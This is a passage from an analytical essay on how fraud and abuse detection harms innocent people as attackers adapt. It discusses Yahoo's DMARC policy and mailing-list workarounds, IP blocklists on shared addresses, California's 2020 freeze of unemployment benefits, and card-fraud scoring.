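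Supporters of the policy also pointed out that list mail was a tiny share of the total. Fortra, which sells email security, cites a study by Agari, which found in early 2014 that only a fraction of a percent of legitimate email failed DMARC because of mailing lists. Even if that is right, the average doesn't show who bears the errors. Suppose Yahoo's users send a million legitimate messages, and 3,000 of them go to lists that add footers. The false positive rate is 0.3% overall but 100% for posts to those lists. Each post may also go to hundreds of people, so counting it as one message understates how many recipients miss out.

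Yahoo knew about these problems. Elizabeth Zwicky, a Yahoo employee quoted in Fidelman's *Yahoo DMARC breakage* (2014), wrote that the company realised that "significant use cases are broken". Virus Bulletin suspected that Yahoo put stopping the heavy abuse of its domain ahead of protecting mailing lists because too few people used them. Yahoo's decision resembles that of the operator who sets a threshold by counting only its own losses, except that here others also had to do most of the repair work.

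### Repairs to mailing lists

List owners had to act quickly, and some of their first measures hurt Yahoo's users further. Levine advised list owners to block posts from yahoo.com addresses and tell affected users to open an account elsewhere. Changing the From line was less drastic. Levine replaced Yahoo addresses with "Address redacted", while the Apache Software Foundation, where about half the lists altered messages, added ".INVALID" to the end of each Yahoo address. With either change, DMARC no longer required a match with yahoo.com.

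Laszlo thought the list owners had no right to complain, because Yahoo had made it clear that it regarded such messages as spam. To get them delivered, he said, "you need to evade their filters just like every other spammer has to". That was harsh, but bystanders did now have to adapt to the detector as adversaries do.

The workaround became permanent, and Herr and Levine report that all mailing-list software now has some way of rewriting the From line. Some programs substitute the list's own address, while others build a special one, so that bob@example.com might become bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. Herr and Levine call these methods "far from ideal", though list operators accept them as unavoidable. One drawback is that readers get used to seeing a friend's name beside an address that isn't the friend's, and a forger who has stopped using the real domain would show them the same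 thing. Turnbull predicted in 2014 that spammers would copy the lists' workarounds and that Yahoo and AOL would respond with even stricter rules.

Engineers also looked for a way to leave the From line unchanged. *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019) proposed that each service handling a message should record whether it passed authentication checks on arrival, then sign that record. When Alice posts to a list, the list notes that her message passed DMARC, signs the note and adds its footer. The message now fails DMARC at Gmail, but Gmail can read the list's signed note and deliver Bob's copy anyway.

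A spammer can sign a false ARC note, because the signature proves only who wrote it. Gmail therefore has to know which of the thousands of mailing lists and forwarding services to trust. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that nobody managed to build a reputation system on that scale. Even the early adopters relied on fixed lists of approved services, which are little help to a small club that isn't on them. ARC also doesn't record what a service changed in a message, so a receiver can't distinguish a harmless footer from a new link to a phishing site.

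Adams and Levine recommend that operators stop relying on ARC, and they put their hopes in DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM that would sign each message's source and destination. Seth Blank (2026), who co-wrote ARC, disagrees, and wrote in January that he had seen evidence of strong adoption. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains email standards, revived a working group solely to settle the matter. The group's charter, reproduced in the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) Internet Drafts*, set November 2026 as the target for requesting ARC's retirement. In late July, members were still debating whether they had a consensus, according to the IETF's mailing-list archive (2026).

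The revised DMARC standard, published in May 2026, favors the list owners' position on the main point. A domain whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a "reject" policy. Before doing so anyway, it should spend at least a month on "none", then an equal period on "quarantine", and compare the results. Receivers must not refuse a message solely because of a "reject" policy. Without other evidence, they must treat a failing message as though the policy were "quarantine". Under those rules, Bob's copy might have gone to his spam folder, but he would have kept his subscription.

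Herr and Levine write that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail, that few organisations consider how their policies affect it, and that advice in the standard is unlikely to change either habit. Twelve years after Yahoo's change, receivers still frequently reject list mail if the list has left the From line unchanged. Most lists avoid this problem only because their owners changed their software.

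Yahoo gave four weeks' notice before it extended the policy to two smaller domains, ymail.com and rocketmail.com, in November 2015. It had given no warning in April 2014, and that caused much of the damage. This suggests that an operator can sometimes spare bystanders a good deal of harm while keeping the stricter rule.

### One internet address for hundreds of homes

Unlike DMARC, which checks a name, a blocklist usually checks an internet address, the number that tells other computers where to send their replies. Websites and mail providers use lists of addresses that people have used to send spam, attack other machines or try to guess passwords. Blocking an address works well if it belongs to one person or company for a long time, but addresses are often shared or reassigned.

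The older and still very common form of internet address, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion of them. By the early 2010s, the regional bodies that hand them out had run short of unused ones. Internet providers responded by making customers share:

1. A home router gives each phone and laptop a private address and sends all their traffic out under a single address for the household.
2. The provider repeats the trick with equipment called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which replaces the addresses of many households with one public address.
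3. The provider's equipment remembers which connection belongs to which household, so replies reach the right one. The website at the other end sees only the public address.

Hundreds or even thousands of people can share one IP address. Unlike people who choose a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location, they usually don't know they are sharing. IPv6, a newer address format, has enough addresses for everyone, but its adoption has been slow.

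People also share addresses over time. Many providers assign a customer an address for a day or so, then give it to somebody else. If the first customer's computer sends spam, the second may get an address that is already blocked.

### How often blocklists name shared addresses

In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020), Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues looked for both kinds of sharing in 151 public blocklists, which they monitored for 83 days over two periods in 2019 and 2020.

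Ramanathan and colleagues searched BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, for addresses that several people used at the same time. If two BitTorrent programs with different identities answered from the same address at once, at least two users were sharing it. To find addresses that pass from one user to another, they used 16 months of records from RIPE Atlas, a project whose volunteers plug small measuring devices into their home networks. When a device's address changed about once a day, they treated all 256 addresses in the surrounding block as ones that the provider reassigns daily.

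About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one address with several simultaneous users, and about 53% contained at least one that the provider reassigned daily. These percentages make the problem look worse than it is, because a list with tens of thousands of entries counts even if it has only one such address. Of the 2.2 million addresses on the lists, Ramanathan and colleagues identified 29,700 (about 1.3%) as shared and 22,700 (about 1%) as reassigned daily. But their methods miss many such addresses. The first detects a shared address only if at least two people behind it are using BitTorrent, and the second relies on RIPE Atlas devices, which are mostly in Europe and North America, where addresses are more plentiful.

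The study's most quoted result is that a listing could affect as many as 78 legitimate users for as long as 44 days, but both figures are maximums. Of the listed addresses with simultaneous users, 68.5% had only two detected users and 97.8% had fewer than ten. Listings lasted an average of ten days for these addresses and three days for the reassigned ones. Even the maximums may be too low, because the count of 78 includes only BitTorrent users and the longer monitoring period lasted 44 days, so some listings could have lasted longer.

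Ramanathan and colleagues counted people who would be at risk of being refused service if a website or mail provider used the list, but they did not observe any refusals. Some of those people may also have been responsible for the abuse. The study's survey of 65 network operators suggests that the risk is real, since 85% used blocklists from outside their organisation and 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about address sharing, 56% thought that carrier-grade sharing made the lists less accurate, and 76% thought that reassigning addresses did.

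In APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), Ramanathan suggests a gentler rule, in which operators keep a separate "greylist" of shared addresses and send traffic from these addresses for closer inspection instead of refusing it. This suits a spam filter, which can delay a message without much harm, much better than a website under a flood of traffic. For a flood, the study recommends blocking everything on the list, even if that shuts out some innocent people.

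### Slower service at shared addresses

Giotsas and Fayed (2025), in *One IP address, many users*, studied shared addresses at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. They trained a classifier to recognise carrier-shared addresses from the variety of devices, connections and destinations behind them, then compared how Cloudflare's systems and its customers treated traffic from these addresses and from others.

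Cloudflare's detector, which scores each request for signs that it came from a bot, showed no bias against addresses shared by carriers' customers. It labelled 4.8% of requests as bot traffic at the median shared address and 4.7% at the median for other addresses. The averages were 7% for shared addresses and 13.1% for the others, so shared addresses had, if anything, a smaller proportion of bot traffic. Yet Cloudflare's customers limited the rate of requests from shared addresses three times as often as from other addresses.

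The likely reason is that shared addresses send more requests. Suppose a website allows 100 requests a minute from each address, which is plenty for a household that makes five. If 40 such households share an address, they make 200 requests a minute, and the website starts turning some of them away even though no bot is involved. In a related presentation, *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues report that carrier-shared addresses generate proportionally 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. The threefold difference is not adjusted for this volume, so it doesn't show that website owners distrust the people at shared addresses. They may have set a limit with one household in mind.

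The burden probably falls most heavily on poorer countries. North American and European organisations received most of the large blocks of addresses decades ago, before much of the world was online. Brazil, India and the United States have the most carrier-shared addresses, but Africa and Central and South-East Asia have the highest proportion of them. African providers also seem to put more people behind each shared address. Giotsas and colleagues mapped only where addresses are shared, so the link to blocking is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

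Knowing which addresses are shared lets operators set fairer limits. But if websites become more lenient toward carrier-shared addresses, attackers will have more reason to send their traffic through those addresses.

### Attackers on household connections

Attackers can already do this with residential proxies. A proxy relays someone else's traffic, so the traffic reaches a website from the proxy's address instead of the customer's. When proxies run in data centres, website operators can block whole ranges of addresses while affecting few households. A residential proxy runs on a phone, computer or television box in somebody's home, sometimes because the owner installed an app without realising that it contained proxy software. Someone who rents access to thousands of these devices can route each login attempt through a different home, so the attempts appear to come from the households instead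 of the attacker.

Blocking the household's address can be almost useless against such an attacker. If the renter uses an address for one hour and a blocklist then keeps it for ten days, the block affects the household long after the attacker has gone. Ten days was the average for simultaneously shared addresses in Ramanathan and colleagues' study. If the household is also behind carrier-grade equipment, the block affects the neighbours too.

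Proxies are also hard to distinguish from ordinary home connections. Giotsas and Fayed's classifier was right about 98% of the time, but its main mistake was to label VPN and proxy addresses as carrier-shared, mostly where ordinary broadband customers used addresses in the same block of 256. An operator that used those labels to decide which addresses to treat leniently would let some proxy traffic through, while blocking all 256 addresses would also block the broadband customers.

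Disrupting a residential proxy network can protect websites without putting any household on a blocklist, because it cuts devices off from the customers who rent them. In January 2026, Google took legal action against domains that controlled IPIDEA, one of the largest of these networks. Customers can still move to another network.

### Separating scarcity from adaptation

Residential proxies make the harm from shared addresses worse, but they didn't create it. A simple calculation shows how the two causes combine. Let q be the chance that a household has a device sending abusive traffic, and n the number of households behind an address. If any abuse is enough to put the address on a blocklist, and households are independent of each other, then:

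chance of a listing = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose one household in 1,000 has such a device at first, and attackers then adapt by recruiting more devices until two in 1,000 have one.

| Households with an abusive device | Address used by 1 household | Address shared by 300 households |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 45% |

Scarcity raises the risk from 0.1% in the left column to 26% in the right, with no change in what attackers do. Adaptation by attackers adds another 19 percentage points down the right column, but only a tenth of a percentage point for a household with its own address. Adaptation therefore does the most damage where addresses are already scarce.

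Rate limits can harm people who share addresses because of scarcity even when there is no abuse, as the example of the 40 households shows. Cloudflare's threefold difference therefore doesn't measure how much adversaries have harmed bystanders. Attackers who share the addresses may account for some of the difference, but a single comparison between shared and unshared addresses isn't enough to determine how much.

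A better test would follow the same addresses over time, because carriers are slow to change how they share addresses among customers, while a proxy network can lose many of its devices in a few days. If fewer household addresses appear on blocklists soon after a takedown like the one against IPIDEA, and there is no similar drop among addresses that had never carried its traffic, the difference is a fair estimate of the harm that network was causing. The estimate would be too low if the renters had already switched to proxies in other people's homes.

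## California's freeze on unemployment benefits during the pandemic

Wrongly stopping a household's benefits can leave it unable to pay the rent, a much more serious harm than wrongly blocking it from a website. At the end of 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment insurance, stopped paying more than a million claims that a contractor's software had flagged as possible fraud. At least half of the people it then sent for identity checks were who they said they were. EDD froze the claims in response to fraud on an enormous scale, but there is little sign that fraudsters had adapted to an earlier detector. Much of the harm came from EDD acting late and cutting people off without warning. A second freeze a year later, after fraudsters had turned to disability benefits, provides better evidence of adaptation.

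### Emergency money and stolen identities

California ordered businesses to close in March 2020. That April, the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) received nearly 2.4 million claims, about 13 times as many as a year earlier, according to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021). Congress had just created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), a temporary benefit for self-employed people and others not covered by regular unemployment insurance. These claimants had no employer to confirm their wages or that they had lost work. Congress also added $600 a week to benefits until July, and states had to backdate PUA claims to the week the claimant lost work. One claimant, whose identity EDD could not confirm, applied in August, reported having lost work 26 weeks earlier and received almost $22,000 in back payments.

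Organised groups inside and outside the United States filed claims in other people's names. EDD's basic check compared a claimant's Social Security and driving licence numbers with official records, which stolen details can match. When something didn't match, staff were supposed to stop the payment and ask for documents. But until late July, two employees checked daily lists of suspicious claims by hand, and each list that the auditor sampled had more than 1,000 entries. In September, EDD identified 26,000 addresses with an unusual number of claims, including one with more than 1,700, but acted on only 10,000 of them.

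EDD also made an expensive mistake that showed how often its identity alerts flagged real claimants. From April to August, it lifted a stop on paying people whose identities were in doubt, wrongly believing that other safeguards would catch fraud. It paid more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims that it now considers potentially fraudulent, and $490 million on 93,000 claims whose owners it later confirmed. So about 55% of the claims that EDD paid despite an alert came from real claimants, as did a similar share of the claims it later froze.

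By late December, EDD had been unable to confirm claimants' identities on more than 2.2 million of the 9.5 million claims filed since March. It had already paid $10.4 billion on about 597,000 of these unconfirmed claims.

### The screening and the identity check

In December 2020, EDD had the information company Thomson Reuters run 9.7 million claims through its Pondera fraud software. EDD did not explain at the time what the software checked for. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser, complained about this in *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021).

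The Employment Development Department's later *Fraud Tools Assessment* gives a general idea of how the software works. It looks for claims that share a home address, email address or internet address, dead claimants, and unusual patterns of behaviour. It also checks employers, matches claimants against lists used for fraud detection and gives each claimant a risk score. The assessment refers throughout to "business rules", so people probably wrote much of the detector by hand, though it may have learned some of the scoring from data. Such rules can easily flag honest people. For example, four restaurant workers who share a flat and lose their jobs in the same week will file four claims from one address.

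Many claimants lost access to their benefits on New Year's Eve. EDD began notifying them on 6 January. To get their money back, most had to prove their identity through ID.me, a private company that EDD had started using for new claims in October:

1. The claimant submits an identity document and a photo or video of their face.
2. Software compares the face with the picture on the document.
3. If the automated check fails, the claimant joins a video call with an ID.me employee, who tries to confirm the identity in person.

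The video call needs a good internet connection, which some parts of California don't have. In early 2022, the wait for a call was about 76 minutes, although EDD says it later fell to three minutes. The Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 4's *Agenda* (2022) cites the State Auditor's finding that 20% of legitimate applicants failed to verify their identities through ID.me.

EDD's assessment covers everyone who used ID.me from October 2020 to December 2022. Of 7.8 million people, 4.1 million completed the check, 2.6 million failed it and 1.1 million gave up. The assessment also estimates that ID.me stopped 2.64 million fraudsters, slightly more than the number who failed. That estimate can be right only if nearly everyone who failed was a fraudster or if many of those who gave up were. Either is possible, but the auditor's 20% figure makes the first hard to believe.

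### Counting the wrong flags

The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) reports that the screening flagged 1.1 million claims and that EDD eventually confirmed 600,000 of them as legitimate. A month later, the office's *LAO Report Overview* (2022) put the number of legitimate claims at "more than 600,000". Precision, the share of flags that were right, was therefore 45% at best. The false positive rate was much lower but still substantial. Even if all 8.6 million claims that the software passed were honest, it wrongly flagged 600,000 of 9.2 million honest claims, or 6.5%.

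The true number of wrong flags is probably higher, because the 600,000 includes only people who got through the identity check. EDD's progress report of 18 February 2021, seven weeks after the freeze, shows how many had not. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives these figures for the 1.1 million people whom EDD had told to verify their identity:

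| Position on 18 February 2021 | People or claims |
|---|---|
| Identity verified | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

About 90,000 are missing from this list. More importantly, the number of verified claimants later rose from 409,000 to 600,000, so at least 191,000 of the people still unverified in mid-February, or 28%, were legitimate.

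Others never replied. The Legislative Analyst's Office says many claimants had little reason to answer because they had already used up their benefits, and some may have given up after trying to send documents. If honest people in the frozen group failed ID.me as often as the auditor found among applicants generally, about 750,000 of them must have tried for 600,000 to pass, which would mean 68% of the flags were wrong. This is a rough guess, and it leaves out honest people who never tried. It may also count a few correct flags as wrong, since some fraudsters could have fooled ID.me and a person with a genuine identity can still be ineligible for benefits.

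News reports often say that EDD froze 1.4 million claims. The Employment Development Department (2021) gave the State Auditor that figure and said it had asked more than 1.2 million claimants to verify their identity and over 150,000 to show that they met other conditions. The 1.1 million figure most likely covers the identity group alone, since EDD said in February that it had sent that many people to ID.me. The two counts of that group still differ by about 100,000. If the larger count is right, 50% of the identity flags were wrong instead of 55%.

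EDD's own assessment of its tools points to a similar error rate. The agency credits the Thomson Reuters software with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020. It only began screening pandemic claims with the software that December, so nearly all of those claims must come from the same review. They make up half of the 1.4 million frozen claims, which implies that the other half were not fraudulent.

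(The same two figures turn up again in an unrelated dispute. InsuranceNewsNet's *UnEmployment California besieged with fraud attempts* reports that EDD later told 1.4 million people who had received federal pandemic benefits to prove retroactively that they had been eligible, and that 1.1 million of those cases were unresolved.)

### A larger group cut off over documents

EDD cut off many more people by a simpler rule. Between the start of the pandemic and June 2021, it disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, almost all because it had not received or processed identity documents by the deadline. The Legislative Analyst's Office notes that fewer than 1% of callers reached a member of staff during this period, and that EDD's field offices each had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, so some claimants may well have lost their benefits while their documents sat unopened.

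About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78% of cases. That rate shouldn't be applied to the other 3.2 million. The people who appealed were probably much more honest, since a thief using a stolen name has little reason to ask for a hearing before a judge. The reversals show that about 156,000 disqualifications were wrong, or 4.6% of the total, and the true share could be far higher. The 3.4 million may also include some people from the freeze who never replied, so adding the two groups together could count some people twice.

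For most of this time, the legislature didn't know how many people had lost their claims this way. It had ordered EDD to report weekly how many people the agency found ineligible. EDD reported only 705,000 over the whole period because it left out anyone it had disqualified for breaking a procedural rule.

### Had fraudsters adapted?

In 2020, fraudsters mostly exploited the lack of a good detector. Criminals had used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits before the pandemic, and Pandemic Unemployment Assistance made this far more profitable. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) brought in Thomson Reuters because it had paid billions of dollars to people it couldn't identify. Nothing suggests that fraudsters had first learned to evade a stricter check and forced EDD to flag more claims.

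An earlier episode looks more like a contest between the two sides. New PUA claims jumped unexpectedly in August and early September 2020. Many were for several months of back payments, which still included the $600 supplement for weeks before the end of July. In early September, EDD stopped automatically backdating online claims. This reduced new claims "almost immediately", according to the Employment Development Department's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Report* (2022).

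The end of automatic backdating could plausibly explain the fall in claims, since fraudsters who could no longer collect a lump sum had less reason to apply. But EDD also began acting on suspicious addresses that month and had Bank of America freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards. The California State Auditor could not establish a direct link between the backdating change and the fall in claims. The change also meant that honest self-employed people had to ask separately, by phone or online message, for weeks they were owed.

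### From unemployment to disability benefits

California also pays benefits to workers who can't work because of illness, injury or pregnancy. A doctor or other medical provider has to certify each claim, so fraudsters used stolen details of medical providers as well as claimants. The Employment Development Department (EDD) said in a news release that it had suspended about 27,000 provider accounts and 345,000 claims in the preceding weeks. *California says most halted disability claims are fraudulent* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) covered the freeze in late January.

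According to EDD's annual report for 2021, as the department's new controls stopped fraudulent unemployment claims, criminals began claiming disability benefits instead, using personal details they already had. This would be displacement, with the same thieves moving to a less well-guarded programme.

The timing makes it hard to confirm that tighter checks on unemployment claims pushed fraudsters toward disability benefits. The report dates the surge in disability claims to "early 2021", soon after EDD had introduced ID.me and the Thomson Reuters screening. PUA was still paying large sums then, so better controls would plausibly explain the move. But EDD didn't announce the disability freeze until about a year later, when it described the scam as new. By then PUA had been closed for several months, and fraudsters would have needed another source of money even if EDD had never tightened its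 checks. Both causes may have contributed. The number of disability fraud cases under investigation was almost the same in 2020 (125) and 2021 (124), but investigations can lag well behind the crime, so these figures don't show when the fraud increased.

EDD could test its explanation by checking how many identities in the suspended disability claims had appeared earlier in unemployment claims it blocked. If a high share had, and the disability claims followed soon after the blocks, that would be good evidence that its controls had moved the fraud from unemployment to disability claims.

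It is clearer how bystanders were harmed than how many were. A genuinely ill patient could lose their income because someone had stolen their doctor's identity. The Los Angeles Times reported that EDD had trouble telling honest claims from fraudulent ones and had halted payments to many people with legitimate claims. Patients had to verify their identity through ID.me to restart their payments.

The Employment Development Department (EDD) did indicate its error rate for the doctors. *EDD Weeds Out Disability Insurance Scammers, Verifies Legitimate Medical Providers* says that about 98% of the 27,000 accounts were likely fraudulent. EDD reached this figure by treating every provider as suspect except the 485 who had verified their identity. Assuming that people who don't respond are fraudulent is safer for doctors than for unemployed people, because a working doctor would probably hear from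 patients whose payments had stopped. But EDD published the notice while it was still sorting through the cases, so some honest doctors may not have answered yet.

### Haste, old systems and pressure

EDD's decisions about honest people were often wrong well before the freeze. Since 2014, judges have overturned about half of the decisions that workers appealed, compared with less than a quarter in other states between 2019 and 2021. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, EDD sent about 40% of applications to staff for manual processing, partly because of identity mismatches as small as a middle initial in place of a full middle name. These errors would have occurred even if fraudsters had not adapted.

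Even a simple match against official records produced many false alarms. In 2021, EDD compared claims with lists of prisoners. Staff reviewed the claims that looked fraudulent and disqualified only half of them. Courthouse News reported a lawmaker's account of a single mother who was refused benefits because EDD had wrongly recorded her as a prisoner.

EDD's old systems made matters worse by slowing its fraud reviews. Between March and November 2020, its computers identified more than 840,000 people who seemed to be working while claiming benefits, a sign of either cheating or identity theft. Staff had to mail a form to each employer and process the reply on paper, and they had completed only 113,000 of these reviews by the end of November.

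EDD might have avoided a mass freeze by screening claims when they arrived. The California Senate Republican Caucus' *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline* (2024), a partisan document that cites local television reports, says EDD had a federal grant for Pondera's software in 2013 and dropped the software in 2016 because it cost about $2 million a year. A wrong flag on a new application still harms the applicant by delaying the first payment, but by December 2020, many of the people whom the software flagged had been living on the benefits for months. EDD has screened new claims before payment since January 2021.

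Political pressure probably also contributed. In November 2020, several district attorneys wrote to the governor about fraudulent claims from prisons. The State Auditor was preparing a highly critical report, and federal officials had warned EDD about fraud since the spring. EDD had good reason to show quickly that it was in control, though none of this proves why it stopped payments before telling anyone.

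### The case for the freeze and the identity checks

The fraud was serious enough to justify strong measures. By September 2021, the federal Labor Department's inspector general estimated that fraud might account for up to $87.3 billion in improper unemployment payments nationwide. AEI's *Summary and Analysis of the Stop Unemployment Fraud Act* cites official estimates of at least $191 billion lost in 2020 and 2021, but that figure also includes improper payments that weren't fraud. California lost about $20 billion to fraud, including $810 million paid in the names of about 45,000 prisoners.

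Fraud also hurts bystanders directly. Identity theft victims may receive a tax bill for the benefits or a demand to repay them, and some discover the fraud only when they lose their own jobs and try to claim benefits. Stopping a fraudulent claim early can spare them this.

Nancy Farias, EDD's director, told lawmakers in February 2022 that the department had stopped $120 billion in attempted fraud over two years, according to KPBS's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* (2022). That figure is hard to accept because EDD's later assessment lists about $42 billion for 2020 and 2021 from the Thomson Reuters software and its internal checks. Most of the remainder presumably comes from people who didn't get through ID.me's identity check, some of whom were honest.

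Estimates of the fraud that got through have a similar weakness. EDD attributes $18.7 billion of the $20 billion to PUA and $1.3 billion to the state's regular programme, where it counted a claim as fraudulent if the claimant didn't confirm their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the true figure for the regular programme could be as low as $100 million.

The same analysts concluded that ID.me had substantially sped up payments and "likely also reduced fraud" in the temporary federal programmes, according to Government Technology's *California LAO Urges Reconsideration of Biometric Fraud Detection*, though they didn't measure the reduction. But by February 2022 PUA had ended, and they advised lawmakers to reject further anti-fraud contracts and reconsider requiring face scans. Farias replied that it was dangerous to assume the fraud was over. Michael Bernick, a former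 EDD director, also disputed the analysts' broader criticism, telling Lookout Santa Cruz that they had misunderstood EDD's recent work and the programme's deeper problems.

EDD could have given people three weeks' notice to verify their identities before freezing their claims, as the analysts suggested in 2021. At EDD's average payment of about $282 a week, before any federal supplement, three weeks of benefits come to about $510 million for the 600,000 confirmed claimants and about $420 million for the remaining 500,000. The second figure is the most that fraudsters could have gained from the delay at that rate.

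A department concerned only with its budget would choose the freeze, because it can repay honest claimants later but will rarely recover money from thieves. The choice is much less clear when the harm to claimants is included. Many went several weeks without income, and ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* describes some who had received nothing for at least a month. If a claimant was evicted in the meantime, late payment wouldn't reverse that. The possible loss of $420 million was also only about 2% of the $19.5 billion that EDD had already paid to the claimants it was now asking for identification. Warning all but the most suspicious claimants before freezing their accounts would probably have been better, although it might have led some fraudsters to empty their accounts faster.

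Concern about identity checks later spread beyond California. Hantz (2023) warned of urgent problems with fair access to benefits and the security of face data in *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service*, a memorandum from the federal Labor Department's inspector general. In November 2023, the department told states what to do when people can't verify themselves online or when automated tools flag them as suspicious, as Feathers (2024) noted in *Benefits fraud detection system studies*, a public records request to EDD.

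EDD had already worked with Thomson Reuters in January 2022 to recalibrate the software's rules so that they would flag fewer honest claimants without missing more fraud. EDD wrote in its assessment that it would judge the software by comparing each flag with the final decision on the claim. This is the right way to test the change, provided that EDD doesn't assume that claimants who didn't respond committed fraud. The published version of the assessment lists the number of fraudulent claims prevented and the money saved, but no false positive rate.

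## Card fraud and payments wrongly refused

California's benefits office could count the people who later proved their identity. A bank often can't count the legitimate card payments it refuses, because the customer pays another way or gives up, and nobody records whether the payment was legitimate. Central banks have therefore measured shifts in card fraud much better than the effects on honest customers. When Americans switched to chip cards, fraud in shops fell and fraud in remote payments rose by even more, but no public figures show whether online shoppers then had more legitimate payments refused. In Britain, banks must now refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Losses have since fallen, and banks report holding more payments and freezing more accounts, but they don't say how many belonged to honest customers.

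### How a bank scores a payment

The bank that issued a card has a fraction of a second to approve a payment. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, describe how this works, using data from the Spanish bank BBVA:

1. The shop's terminal or website sends the details of the payment, such as the amount, the time, the country and whether the customer is present.
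2. Software adds facts about the card's past use, such as its average payment and the number of countries where its owner has shopped.
3. A model that has learned from past fraud turns all this into a risk score.
4. The bank combines the score with rules that its staff wrote by hand, then approves the payment, blocks it or sends an alert to an analyst.

The detector is therefore partly learned and partly hand-written. The fraud it looks for is very rare. BBVA's data covered about 904 million payments over three years, and customers reported about 123,000 of them, or one in 7,400, as fraudulent use of a card number.

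### Late labels and missing labels

To retrain the model, the bank needs to know which past payments were fraudulent. For an approved payment, it usually finds out when the cardholder complains. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a working system, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though most were blocked within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that confirming a suspected problem with a detector can take six months or longer. Some cardholders also falsely report their own purchases as fraud to get the money back, and the model then learns to treat a real customer's habits as suspicious.

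A refused payment generates no complaint of this kind, whether it was fraudulent or legitimate, because there is no charge to dispute. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this "endogenous censoring", meaning that the model's decisions determine which labels are missing.

Banks can partly make up for delayed and missing labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines two models, one trained on the delayed labels and the other on recent alerts that investigators have checked. But investigators have time to check only some of the alerts. Banks can also estimate the missing labels. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), estimated labels worked almost as well as the reference labels for choosing which kinds of blocked payment to release, but they could not establish whether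 any particular blocked payment was honest.

A bank can keep refusing honest payments after most of the fraud has stopped, because it has no labels for the payments it refuses. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 payments a day from new customers of airlines, of which 200 are fraudulent, and starts refusing them all. The fraudsters notice and switch to gift cards, until only eight fraudulent payments a day are still for flights. The bank now refuses 800 honest payments to stop eight frauds, and its precision has dropped from 20% to about 1%. In the earlier example of a threshold that falls round by round, the operator could see that everyone it flagged was innocent. This bank can't see its errors, because its recent data contain no approved payments of this kind, and in its older data one in five was fraudulent.

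If the bank approved a random 5% of these payments, it would see about 40 honest ones a day and hardly any fraud, and could then lift the block. Before the fraudsters left, approving the same share would have let through ten frauds a day.

*PixSim* (2026), a simulation of Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, gives a rough idea of how much an out-of-date model harms honest people. False blocks were 5% to 14% higher when the mix of frauds had changed since the model was trained. This is a prediction of harm, since the simulation did not observe real customers.

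### Chip cards and the move to remote fraud

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes a counterfeit much harder to use in a shop. But the chip doesn't stop someone from typing a stolen card number into a website. In *Why US Card Fraud Is Now Present and Accounted For*, Cordray (2016) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta predicted that chips would push American fraud towards remote payments, as they had in other developed countries.

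The share of in-person spending that used a chip then rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, used a Federal Reserve survey of card networks to measure fraud in both years:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
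| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | About $15.40 | $18.71 |
| All card fraud per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 |

(The remote rate for 2015 is calculated from the other figures.)

Part of the increase in remote fraud came from growth in remote spending. If both fraud rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, in-person fraud in 2016 would have been about $0.9 billion higher and remote fraud about $0.8 billion lower. The rise in the remote rate therefore offset roughly nine-tenths of the reduction from the lower in-person rate, compared with the 18% of prevented car thefts that moved elsewhere in Mexico.

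Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway. There was no comparison group. In a separate survey of banks, Gerdes and colleagues found that fraud on cards and cash withdrawals had already risen from $7.99 to $10.80 per $10,000 between 2012 and 2015, when few Americans paid by chip. Chips may not explain the whole decline in shops either. The Federal Reserve (2018) reports that counterfeit-card fraud fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, a decrease that accounts for only about half of the drop in in-person fraud. Still, counterfeiting was the only type of card fraud that fell, and Cordray had forecast the shift. The evidence that fraudsters adapted is good, though the exact share of fraud that was displaced is uncertain.

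### Who paid for it

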